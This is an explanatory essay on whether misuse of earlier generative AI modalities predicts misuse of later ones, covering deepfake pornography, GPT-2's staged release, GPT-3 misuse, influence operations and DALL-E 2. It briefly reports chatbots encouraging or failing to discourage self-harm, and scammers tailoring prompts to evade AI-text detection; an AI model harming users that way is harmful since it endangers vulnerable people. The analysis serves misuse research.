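# Using harms observed in one AI modality to predict harms in the next

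## What it means to predict harms from one modality to another

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, speech or video on request. They reached the public in stages. Face-swap videos and fluent text generators appeared in the late 2010s, image generators that anyone could use by typing a description spread in 2022, and voice cloning and video generation improved over the same years. The newest are AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools, accounts or computers with limited human direction, and robots that run on similar models. At each stage, developers and lawmakers had to guess how people would abuse the new kind of system before anyone had the chance to, and they often based their guesses on how people had abused older kinds.

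A system's *modality* is the kind of output or action it produces: text, images, voice, video, actions on a computer, or physical movement. *Misuse* is a person or group's deliberate use of a system in a way that may cause harm. A *no-adversary failure* is harm that a system causes without anybody misusing it, as when a chatbot invents a court ruling and gets a lawyer into trouble. Such failures usually call for different remedies from misuse. *Realised harm* is harm that a real person or organisation suffered, as opposed to harm that a tester showed to be possible. A *precedent* is a record of misuse in an earlier modality that is used as evidence about a later one.

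The balance between misuse and system failure differs considerably by modality. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) manually classified 499 publicly reported incidents by type of output, who was harmed and what went wrong. Text systems accounted for 219 incidents, image systems for 93, video for 76, audio for 49, and systems with several kinds of output for the other 62. Malicious use was the most common failure in every modality except text, where hallucination (the system stating falsehoods as fact) was prominent. Studying only chatbots would therefore have given a poor picture of what people do with image and voice generators. Not all 499 incidents are realised harms, because the coders assumed the worst case when a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed.

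### The parts of a misuse trajectory

A modality's *misuse trajectory* is the course that its misuse takes. Whether an older trajectory "predicts" a newer one is too vague a question to answer, because one might want to predict at least four things: the type of harm, how soon after release it appears, how large it grows, and which safeguards reduce it. For example, someone might warn that criminals will use a new voice cloner to impersonate relatives on the telephone, that this will begin within three months and ruin thousands of families in a year, and that an audible disclaimer would prevent it. If criminals did this two years later, to a few dozen families, and edited out the disclaimer, the warning would have been right about the type of harm but wrong about its timing, its scale, and the safeguard.

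Safeguards probably carry over worst from one modality to the next, since they depend on who controls a system as well as on what it produces. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared reported incidents involving self-driving cars with those involving deepfakes, AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. After a fatal crash in 2018, Uber immediately suspended its self-driving operations, and regulators in several states opened investigations. No single company could suspend deepfake software in the same way. Users had copied the code thousands of times on GitHub, a site for sharing software, before any organization existed to govern it, and no one could recall the copies.

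Abraham and colleagues also estimated how deepfake incidents changed after particular interventions. Their adjusted measure fell by 1.78 standard deviations after a TikTok policy of August 2020, while later, more ambitious measures such as the EU AI Act showed either no effect or the opposite of the intended one. The TikTok figure is somewhat doubtful because recorded deepfake incidents were close to zero that year, so there was little to reduce. The point about control still seems sound. A forecaster could predict the harm correctly and still recommend a safeguard that nobody was in a position to apply.

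### Shared features and shared causes

To predict harms from one modality to another, we reason that an earlier system had features F and people used it to do harm H, and the new system also has F, so we should expect H. This is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives nearly the same general form, but adds that the conclusion may be that the new case has either H or something similar to H. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and how much support it gets depends on F.

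Counting similarities doesn't show how strong such an argument is. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody concludes that congruent line segments do. Extra similarity can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might have existed on Mars. Mars today is colder than ancient Mars was, and so more like Antarctica, but cold is an obstacle to life, so ancient Mars is the better candidate. Similarly, two generators that share a strict content filter are more alike than two that don't, but the shared filter is a reason to expect less abuse from both.

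Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1966 that in an argument from analogy, the known similarities must be causally related to the feature one wants to predict. She added that the argument fails if the newer case lacks something causally essential in the older one. Paul Bartha's later account is similar but less strict. Bartha asks for a "prior association", which is a clear connection in the older case between the shared features and the predicted one. He also asks for "potential for generalization", which means there is some reason to think the same connection could hold in the newer case and no critical difference that would prevent it.

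A prediction from one modality to another can rest on correlation, without a known cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning too, though he had no causal account linking those properties to this one. But he had a long list and could test his prediction by experiment. Forecasters have only a handful of AI modalities to compare, so correlation is of little use to them, and they can hardly avoid asking what caused the harm.

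The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and holds that each analogy rests on particular facts about the case. His view is compatible with the practical advice to find out how the harm came about. This advice matters more for distant comparisons, such as the one between AI and nuclear technology that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) traced through 43 works.

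How strong a conclusion the forecaster wants also matters. The encyclopedia distinguishes arguments meant to show that a claim is probable from arguments meant to show only that it deserves investigation. Harms observed in one earlier modality will usually support the weaker conclusion. That may be enough to justify testing for a harm before release, but it is far from enough to estimate how many people will suffer it.

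### From photographs to video, but not to text

"Undressing" tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. When the subject is an adult who has not agreed, the result is non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII. Li and colleagues found that, where incident reports identified the tool, its makers had built it on an open-source model such as the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Several features make these tools harmful. The user needs only a photograph of a real person, and most people have some online. The output looks like that person's body, so it humiliates them whether or not viewers believe it. Using the tools takes no skill and no cooperation from the victim. And because the underlying model has open weights, meaning files that anyone can download, run and modify, no company can refuse the request.

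Suppose a video generator can animate a photograph the user supplies. As with still images, the output shows a recognisable person who has no say in it. Video takes more computation, and a clip may be short or clumsy. Those differences affect when the abuse arrives and how far it spreads, but they give no reason to expect a different type of abuse. So the precedent supports forecasting the same harm in video. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, behind a filter that works, the forecast should be for abuse on a smaller scale.

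A chatbot and an image generator have a lot in common. The same company may sell both under one subscription, both may have learned from material collected off the web, and both may answer typed requests. But the harm came from showing a person's body, which text cannot do, and not from any of these shared features. A user could have a chatbot write a sexual story about a named classmate or draft blackmail messages. These are real harms that might fall under the "something similar" clause, but they are not the same abuse. A forecaster has to define the type of harm in advance, and fairly narrowly, because a forecaster who stretched the category afterwards to include them could never be wrong.

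### Competing precedents and the extrapolator's circle

Harms from video are easier to predict because photographs are the obvious precedent. Voice cloning is harder because it has several precedents, and the forecast depends on which one we pick. It copies a real person's likeness, as face-swap tools do, which suggests sexual abuse and fabricated statements by politicians. People can use it over the telephone, which suggests the kinds of theft telephone fraudsters already commit. It can also read out machine-written text in bulk, which suggests spam and propaganda.

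Statisticians and philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. A single case belongs to many classes with different track records, and those records alone don't determine which class to use. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. New AI modalities arrive one at a time, and there have been perhaps half a dozen, so a forecaster has to choose between precedents by asking which one works by the same mechanism as the new modality.

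That runs into a second difficulty, which the philosopher Daniel Steel called the *extrapolator's circle* in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. To know that the old case is a good guide to the new one, we must know that the two are alike in causally relevant ways. But if we knew that much about the new case, we might not need the old one.

Steel's main example, which Trott describes at length in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, concerns aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce. They cause cancer in rats, but experiments did not find the effect in mice. Researchers could not ethically test whether people respond more like rats or mice, so they compared the stages of the process at which the species were most likely to differ. Mice detoxify the poison very effectively in the second phase of metabolism, but rats and humans do not, so the rat was the better guide. Steel calls this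 method comparative process tracing. If it escapes the extrapolator's circle, it does so because researchers can compare a few well-chosen stages instead of the whole process.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains why the method helps less with forecasts. The aflatoxin researchers already had human populations that had eaten the poison and had liver cancer, and wanted to know whether the poison had caused the cancer. A forecaster cannot yet observe either the cause or the effect. Khosrowi's example is free bed nets, which reduce malaria only if people hang them properly. In some places people might fish with them. Until nets are handed out in a region, existing data from there can't show what people would do with them. Khosrowi suggests studying links in the causal chain separately, for instance by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents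 how they would use a net.

AI developers can do something like the mosquito test. Before release, they can check whether a video model accepts a stranger's photograph, whether determined testers can get past its filter, and whether outsiders will be able to download the weights. They cannot test how many people will want to abuse the model, or how social media companies and police will respond. Interviewing prospective abusers is unlikely to work, though the forums where they trade advice about older tools may be a fair substitute. If this is right, precedent should be a better guide to the type of harm than to its scale, because the type depends largely on things a developer can inspect.

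### Scoring a forecast

It is easy to find a precedent that fits after a harm has occurred, so a fair test needs a dated forecast published before the system's release. Researchers can then compare the forecast with the later record, separately for type of harm, timing, scale and safeguards.

A prediction from one modality to another also needs a baseline. Fraud, sexual abuse, harassment and propaganda all existed before generative AI, so a person who knew nothing about the technology could have predicted that they would continue with new tools. A warning that people will use a new generator for scams and pornography does no better than that, even if it comes true. To beat this baseline, a forecaster who studied earlier modalities must be right about something more specific, such as which people will be the main targets, whether the harm will take weeks or years to appear, or whether a filter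 on the official product will make any difference once open-weight rivals exist.

Predictions based on the baseline and the precedents can miss new kinds of harm because they rely only on past experience. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Lucretius problem. It divides possible catastrophes into events that have happened, events that someone has imagined, and events that nobody has thought of, and shows in a mathematical model that an estimate from observed events alone does worse than one that also draws on invented scenarios. The result concerns catastrophes and depends on the model's assumptions about the cost of writing and assessing scenarios, but it is still a reason to search the later record for harms that no forecaster named, as well as those that forecasters did name.

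A forecast can also turn out false because people acted on it. If a developer reads a warning and blocks uploads of real faces, the abuse may never appear on that product, and the warning will look mistaken even though it was useful. Comparing products sometimes helps, for example when one company adds the block and another releases a similar model without it. Often there is no such pair, and nobody can tell whether the abuse would have happened without the block.

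### What incident databases count

Much of the later record comes from incident databases. The best known, the AI Incident Database, is crowdsourced and held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, most of them from news coverage. Before a case gets in, somebody usually has to notice the harm, suspect that AI was involved, and tell a journalist who finds it worth a story. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count therefore depends on at least three things: how readily people report incidents, how many people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm.

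Their worked case shows how much trends in reported incidents, total harm and the rate of harm can differ. They asked how many conversations per year between American users and chatbots had the chatbot encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it. The AI Incident Database held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Using figures published by OpenAI, and assuming other chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, they estimated 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought help of this kind tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. So the database entries rose sixfold, the estimated harm rose by about two thirds, and the rate per conversation fell by nearly half. The estimates are rough, and their own calculation gave only about 59% weight to the reading that exposure was growing while the rate of harm fell. Even if the estimates were far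 off, the twelve entries would still be a tiny fraction of the harmful conversations in 2025.

Abraham and colleagues checked the news-based AI Incident Database against California's collision reports for self-driving cars, which are a better benchmark than estimates. The state requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, it received between 1 and 22 reports a month, while the database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, and none in more than half the months. The correlation between the two series was 0.123. When the researchers sorted each month into a phase, such as rare or rapidly expanding, the two sources agreed 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% by chance. Part of the gap may be due to scope, since the news-based series also included Tesla driver-assistance crashes and a few incidents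 outside California. These crashes did not involve misuse, which has no comparable legal record, and there is no obvious reason why news coverage should track misuse any better.

The errors run in several directions. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that the method favours sudden and alarming events over slow harms such as growing dependency. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public excitement about AI inflates the number of reports, while each incident gets less coverage as the technology becomes routine, and underreporting is probably the much larger effect. These shifts in coverage can distort comparisons between modalities. If the press reported every abuse of a new video tool but stopped reporting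 machine-written fraud, the counts would show misuse moving from text to video even if it had not. The misuse dataset that Google DeepMind researchers compiled from media reports may have the same problem.

Databases can still help trace parts of a trajectory, since a well-documented case proves that a type of harm has happened and that it began no later than the date of that case. Even dates need care. Recorded deepfake incidents jumped in 2023, but when Abraham and colleagues adjusted for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, the break in the trend appeared in March 2022. A lack of recorded cases is much weaker evidence that a harm has not happened, and counts are a weak basis for judging the scale of a harm or whether a safeguard worked.

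Deliberate harms are the hardest to measure, because attackers hide what they do and failed attacks go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify the trend in either. They could classify the trend in voice-clone fraud only by using the whole population at risk as the denominator, though they wanted to use the number of people fraudsters had tried to deceive. For sexual deepfakes, which are now common enough to show up in surveys of the general population, they recommend such surveys and platform data over incident counts.

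## The first forecasts: face-swap video and text generators, 2017–2022

Large-scale misuse of generative AI began with video, not text. On 2 November 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum where people put the faces of female celebrities into pornographic films. OpenAI did not announce GPT-2, the first text generator to cause much public alarm, until February 2019. Anyone forecasting the misuse of GPT-2 therefore already had more than a year of face-swap video as evidence.

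Reddit removed the forum on 7 February 2018, too late to stop the practice. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) describes how the practice spread. The forum's founder had given the face-swapping code to open-source programmers, who put it on GitHub and kept improving it. The first website devoted to deepfake pornography registered its address the same month Reddit removed the forum. By 2019, people with no technical skill could order a custom video for as little as $2.99. One service asked for 250 photographs of the target and took two days.

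### The 2019 count

Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that builds tools for detecting deepfakes, found 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019, up 84% from 7,964 in December 2018. They reported that 96% were pornographic. Sites devoted to deepfake pornography held 13,254 of the videos and mainstream pornography sites held 802, together just under 96% of the total.

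The count covered only sources on the English-language internet and could not include privately shared videos. Searching YouTube for "deepfake" returned too many videos that only discussed the subject, so the researchers counted the output of specialist channels instead and probably missed some harmless fakes elsewhere. They also included a few pornographic videos that may not have involved AI. The main finding still seems to hold, because pornography would fall below half of the total only if they had missed more than 13,000 non-pornographic videos.

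Their description of the victims calls for more caution. On the five largest pornographic sites they analysed, every identified subject was a woman, and 99% worked in entertainment. But the researchers identified subjects by looking up names from the videos' titles in Wikidata, a public database that mostly covers well-known people. A classmate or former girlfriend would not be in it, so the figures show that celebrities were targets but not that private individuals rarely were.

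Ajder told Tech Times (2019) that people were arguing about politics and fraud while forgetting a kind of abuse that was already harming many women. The forecasts of the period mostly support his criticism.

### Forecasts from workshops and libraries

The best-known early forecast, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), came out in February 2018, the month Reddit closed the forum. It had 26 authors from universities, companies and campaign groups. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier and covered technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years.

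Brundage and colleagues asked what AI would make easier, and who would take advantage. Phishing messages, for example, trick people into giving up passwords or money. A criminal could send a crude message to a million people, or spend hours researching one person to write something that person would believe, which is called spear phishing. Automating the research and writing would remove this trade-off, so they expected more attackers, more attacks and more targets. They also expected criminals to impersonate people with synthetic speech, terrorists to use drones, and governments or propagandists to use tailored messages and manipulated video.

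Several of the forecasts in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) were good on the type of harm. They are harder to score for timing, because the paper called attacks likely "if adequate defenses are not developed" without giving numbers or dates. A more serious problem is that its executive summary mentions manipulated video as a means of political deception but omits sexual abuse, which was its main use by the time the paper was published. The workshop behind the paper took place nine months before the Reddit deepfakes forum opened, so the participants had no such cases to discuss.

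King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) had the same difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, a review of academic work. In October 2017 they searched five databases for research on how AI might contribute to each major category of crime. Under sexual offences, two of the databases returned one article each and two returned none. They drew from this literature the worry that humanlike "sexbots" might make sexual offences seem normal, which they themselves called speculation. The forum opened within weeks of their search. They had deliberately excluded threats without scientific support, a reasonable rule, but one that kept them from anticipating an abuse that hobbyists invented before any academic had written about it.

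### The 2018 wager

Some researchers made a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong. *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal during the 2018* (2018) describes their bet on whether, by the end of 2018, someone would make a deepfake of a political candidate that drew more than two million views before anyone debunked it. The stakes were Manhattan cocktails for those who said yes and tropical tiki drinks for those who said no.

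The election evidence supported the sceptics. Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics programme at Harvard and MIT, wrote in Undark's *How Worried Should We Be About Deepfakes?* (2018) that deepfakes had not appeared in that November's US midterm elections. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* likewise found no credible evidence of an effect. Hwang argued that propagandists want to spread as much as possible with as few resources as possible, and that deepfakes took data, computing power and expertise but offered little in return. That autumn, the White House had shared a video in which a change of speed was enough to make the reporter Jim Acosta look aggressive.

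Hwang then bet that deepfakes would not feature significantly in the 2020 elections either. In September 2020, *Deepfakes are coming for American democracy. Here's how we can prepare* (Hwang and Watts, 2020) reported that full deepfakes were still not playing a major role, though politicians were sharing videos edited by ordinary means. An article collected by the AI Incident Database reaches the same conclusion about the 2022 midterms, arguing that the technology was still not realistic or accessible enough for political disinformation.

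That explanation is incomplete, because the same technology was already accessible enough for people to make thousands of pornographic videos. A pornographic fake does harm even when viewers can tell it is fake, whereas a political hoax has to fool them. Pornographic fakes could therefore be cruder and spread years earlier. A forecaster who asked only when the technology would become convincing would have expected sexual abuse to begin later than it did.

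The wager's terms also did not cover harm from a real video. In late 2018, Gabon's government released a New Year's address by President Ali Bongo, who had been out of public view for months. Bongo looked odd, and some people, including a Gabonese politician, called the video a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the president's appearance as proof that something was wrong. Later forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, as Ajder and colleagues recount. Nobody can say whether the soldiers would have acted anyway, but suspicion of deepfakes did political damage in a country where nobody had shown that a deepfake existed.

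Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia, called deepfakes the "dog that never barked" and argued that people had heard too much about them for anyone to be fooled. Lawfare's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* disputed this. Giles and Hwang were right about the elections they had seen, but Hwang's further suggestion in 2018 that deepfakes might never pose a significant threat has held up less well. By April 2026, deepfakes were common enough that The American Prospect had published *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes*.

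### Ranking 20 crimes

Researchers at University College London tried to compare threats more systematically. According to their press release *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), they collected 20 ways AI might assist crime over the next 15 years from academic papers, news reports and fiction. Then 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government spent two days ranking the crimes by how much harm they would do, how much criminals would profit, how easy they would be to carry out and how hard they would be to stop.

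The workshop met in February 2019. Small groups placed each crime on a grid for each criterion, with a few places at the extremes and more in the middle. The researchers averaged the results, put the four criteria on a common scale, and combined them as follows:

threat = the smaller of (ease + difficulty of stopping) and (harm + profit)

The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second represents how much it matters. The threat score is the smaller of the two, so a crime needs both sums to be high to get a high score. For example, a crime that gets 1 for ease, 1 for difficulty of stopping, −1.5 for harm and 0.5 for profit has sums of 2 and −1. Its threat score is −1, even though it is easy to commit.

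The 15 years run until about 2035, so a crime that had not appeared by 2026 may still do so. A case may also exist that no victim or police force has made public. With those reservations, the ranking compares with the record roughly like this:

| Crime | UCL's concern | Record to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | High | Happened, in fraud and politics |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | No clear case |
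| Tailored phishing | High | Happened |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | No clear case on the scale imagined |
| Large-scale blackmail | High | Hard to tell, since victims keep quiet |
| AI-written fake news | High | Happened, with less effect than feared |
| Military robots in criminal hands | Medium | No clear case |
| Fraudulent products sold as "AI" | Medium | Happened, but needs no working AI |
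| Poisoning training data | Medium | Possible in tests, real harm unclear |
| Learning-based cyberattacks | Medium | Automated attacks happened |
| Autonomous attack drones | Medium | Criminals use drones, but their autonomy is unclear |
| Shutting people out of online services | Medium | Hard to separate from ordinary abuse |
| Tricking face recognition | Medium | Partly, through deepfakes in identity fraud |
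| Manipulating markets | Medium | Possible in simulations, no clear case |
| Exploiting biased algorithms | Low | Already common in 2019 |
| Burglar robots | Low | No clear case |
| Evading AI detection | Low | Partly, as criminals disguise malware and AI text |
| Fake reviews | Low | An old practice that AI makes cheaper |
| AI-assisted stalking | Low | Hard to measure |
| Forged art and music | Low | Easier for digital works, losses unclear |

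Three of the six crimes in the top group clearly happened. On impersonation, *AI Crime* (Maras, 2026) describes how deepfakes let criminals take on real or invented identities for other frauds, including in real estate. Maras says only that criminals have "supposedly" used deepfakes in several of the reported cases, since it is often hard to prove that a caller's face or voice was synthetic. There is better evidence for tailored phishing, from developers who watched criminals write the messages.

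The forecast about AI-written fake news deserves only half a point. People did produce it, but the UCL participants rated it highly because they expected it to influence events such as elections. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the evidence from 2024, a year of many national elections, and concluded that the large effects people had predicted from generative AI did not occur and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

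The self-driving incidents in the databases are unintended crashes, which counts against the forecast that driverless vehicles would be used in attacks. The UCL participants had thought such attacks would be easy to commit once the cars existed, though also fairly easy to stop with barriers. Learning-based cyberattacks, by contrast, probably belonged in the top group. *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, reports that AI has let criminals automate the attacks themselves as well as the malware.

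Some of the correct predictions were no better than assuming that existing crimes would continue. In 2019, companies were already gaming search engines and people were already writing fake reviews. Swindlers had long sold impressive-looking devices that did not work.

The strangest thing about the list is that its 20 items don't include making sexual images of people without their consent. This was the most common use of deepfakes when the workshop met, and pornography made up nearly all the videos that Deeptrace counted that summer. The impersonation category could be stretched to cover it, but the examples there were fraud, access to secure systems and fake videos of public figures.

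The criteria may have contributed. According to the press release, AI-assisted stalking ranked low because, although extremely damaging to individuals, it could not operate at scale. Sexual deepfakes would have looked similar in early 2019, when making one took many photographs and some skill or money. Then "nudification" tools reduced the requirement to one photograph. Even a harm that targets one person at a time can affect a great many people if enough users each choose their own victim.

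### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in the same month as the UCL workshop. The model wrote coherent paragraphs of English from a short prompt. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email, and fill social media with automated abuse. The company therefore tried a *staged release*, making the model available in steps while watching for misuse.

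*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released four versions of its language model in stages. The versions differed in their number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. OpenAI released the smallest, with 124 million, in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. The theory was that larger versions would write more reliably, so experience with a small one could inform the decision about releasing the next.

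OpenAI used the nine months for research. In May it published text samples from all four versions of GPT-2 so that others could build detectors. It also gave four outside institutions early access under legal agreements. At Cornell University, Kreps and McCain asked people to judge fake news stories that GPT-2 had written as continuations of a *New York Times* article. When the researchers picked the most readable outputs, people found those from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions it was about 75%, statistically similar to the genuine articles. In a second study the researchers automated the selection and found that going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million, which was a reason to think the last release would add little danger.

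A team at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and the resulting models learned to reproduce each ideology fairly quickly. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest version of GPT-2 about 95% of the time, but only under test conditions. When OpenAI tried a simpler detector on a version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, accuracy fell to 76%.

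OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It divided possible attackers into three tiers: people with few skills, programmers able to build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. It found no direct misuse on public forums. Some people discussed misusing GPT-2, including for spam and phishing, but they showed little understanding of the technology and shared no working code. This talk had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the talk to press coverage of the original announcement, so the announcement's warning about misuse had probably prompted some of it.

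This monitoring could give OpenAI some information about the first two tiers but very little about the third. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that sophisticated criminals and states might be working where OpenAI couldn't see them, and that several governments had experimented with the model.

They also used face-swap video as a precedent. A deepfake app had put face-swapping within reach of unskilled users, and they thought the danger from text generators would likewise grow once someone built an easy interface for producing text in bulk. They called this a substantial threat but said it was hard to predict when it might occur. They drew a sensible lesson from the older modality, that ease of use brings in less skilled attackers, without claiming that the harms would be the same.

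### False alarm or rehearsal

There is a fairly strong case that GPT-2 was a false alarm. Nine months of monitoring turned up almost no sign of harm. Withholding the model also soon stopped giving much protection, because others could build their own. A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 and decided not to publish after talking to other researchers, but a pair at Brown University released a similar model in August, partly to prove it was possible. By November, OpenAI had concluded that keeping the model secret was no longer workable.

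Defenders can reply that staged release was meant to buy time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes it as time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. Some of this happened. Outside researchers produced detectors and measurements that did not exist in February, and other developers, including the Allen Institute for AI and Salesforce, adopted similar precautions for their own models. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), some people still recommended staged release even though the GPT-2 case had started an argument.

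The monitoring can't settle this, because the precautions may have kept misuse low. The months after November 2019, when anyone could download the full model, would have been a better test than the months before. Still, the people OpenAI observed lacked the skill to use even the versions they could get, which suggests that the near-term danger was small. The rehearsal still seems to have been useful, mainly to developers who can keep control of a model between stages. Stability AI lost that control in 2022, when the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the company first offered the model on its own servers.

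### GPT-3 and the wrong safeguard

OpenAI kept GPT-3, a much more capable successor, on its own computers. From June 2020, approved developers could send the model requests over the internet, and OpenAI could monitor their use and cut them off. This gave OpenAI far better evidence than forums had.

In March 2022, OpenAI admitted in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the 2018 forecast, co-wrote the piece. OpenAI had paid particular attention to influence operations, in which a government or other group tries to sway opinion while hiding who it is. It at first designed its rules and detection systems around misleading political content and, for the programming model Codex, malware. It went on to stop hundreds of actors who wanted to use GPT-3 for a much wider range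 of purposes, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

Neither of these looks surprising in hindsight. Spammers sold fake remedies long before GPT-3, and Solaiman and colleagues had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam. OpenAI said it had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse, and had anticipated others without expecting them to be so common. Underestimating how common a misuse will be matters because a company with a limited number of reviewers has to decide what to look for first.

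The retrospective gives no figures for each type of misuse, so it doesn't show that spam was more common than propaganda, let alone more harmful. Propagandists also have more reason to hide than people acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI's findings reflect both what people attempted on its service and what the company was able to recognise as misuse.

The clearest failure was OpenAI's limits on the length of GPT-3's output. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, and OpenAI reasoned that a machine would be most useful for producing more of these. It then ran a pilot study of longer texts and found that the limits had little effect on violations of its policies. OpenAI came to believe that short content, which makes misleading material look popular or spreads it further, could be the greater danger.

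The precedent was unusually close, since both the old propaganda and the new were written text. It still misled OpenAI, because the articles' length was not what had made them harmful. A propagandist with a few paid writers can already produce long articles. A text generator also lets the propagandist invent hundreds of readers who agree with each article, and a length limit does not prevent comments as short as "I saw this happen in my town too".

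### Text misuse in 2024–2026

Later evidence supported the revised view. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes five campaigns that OpenAI shut down in three months: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran, and one run by a commercial company in Israel. All five used OpenAI's models to produce text. One of the Russian groups wrote short political comments for the messaging service Telegram, and some campaigns generated replies to their own posts to appear to have an audience. The Iranian operation still generated and translated long articles for its website.

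None of the five found much of a real audience. OpenAI rated none of them above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads. A score of 2 means that a campaign was active on several platforms but had not spread into genuine communities. The operators also made mistakes, such as publishing messages in which the model refused their requests. The 2019 forecast was right about what propagandists would do with text generators, but as of May 2024 these five campaigns had gained little from them, because the operators could already write and the models did not bring them the readers they lacked.

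By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that most were adding AI to methods they already had. One group of Chinese-language accounts wrote phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese to targets that included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities. The emails were short and polite and appeared to come from an academic or someone in the industry. The operators asked for changes to tone and regional vocabulary, but left implausible contact details in some of the signatures. Brundage and colleagues had expected something close to this in 2018, though a person still adjusted each message. The group was also looking into whether DeepSeek, a Chinese model, could help it build lists of targets and write to them automatically.

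Other users adapted to public discussion of AI text. One scam network asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many people had come to regard as a sign of machine writing. Some groups also used models from more than one company. A Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another developer's video generator. A length limit or content filter on one company's model is a weaker safeguard when the same people can use another company's model.

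OpenAI maintained that its models had given these attackers no new offensive abilities. UNICRI, writing in 2026, holds that AI has changed both the nature and the magnitude of cybercrime over two years. These views conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI was looking for new techniques and UNICRI was looking at how many people can now use the old ones. For example, a criminal can use a chatbot to write a flawless message in a language he doesn't speak, and so commit an old crime against people he couldn't reach before. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the milder conclusion, and it can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines.

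How much harm machine-written text has added therefore remains uncertain. OpenAI's 2025 report comes closest to measuring it with an estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to carry them out. That is encouraging about users' habits, but it doesn't compare harm prevented with harm done, because someone who pastes in a suspicious message is usually protecting one person, while a scammer can send one good message to thousands.

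## Image generators, 2022–2026

OpenAI began letting outsiders try its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Anyone forecasting its misuse had two precedents. Face-swap video suggested that people would make sexual images of women without their consent, and text generators suggested disinformation. Users controlled DALL-E 2 by typing, as they did a text generator, but it could depict human bodies, as face-swap video did.

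Hany Farid, who studies digital forgery at the University of California, Berkeley, based his 2022 warning about image generators on the harms of face-swaps. In Discover Magazine's *Text-To-Image AI*, he wrote that people had already used deepfakes for pornography, fraud and disinformation, and that the new generators could greatly increase all three.

### DALL-E 2's risk document and restrictions

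OpenAI published a document on DALL-E 2's risks alongside the preview. According to Fawzi's newsletter article *DALL·E 2*, the document's headings included explicit content, harassment and exploitation, and disinformation, so OpenAI had named the harms that both precedents suggested. The AI Incident Database quotes a sentence warning of deceptive pictures that could also change how much people trust images in general.

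The document also contained a less obvious forecast, which an article in the AI Incident Database quotes. OpenAI conceded that even a harmless preview might lead to damage, because showing what the technology could do might lead others to invest in it. OpenAI could not restrict other developers' models.

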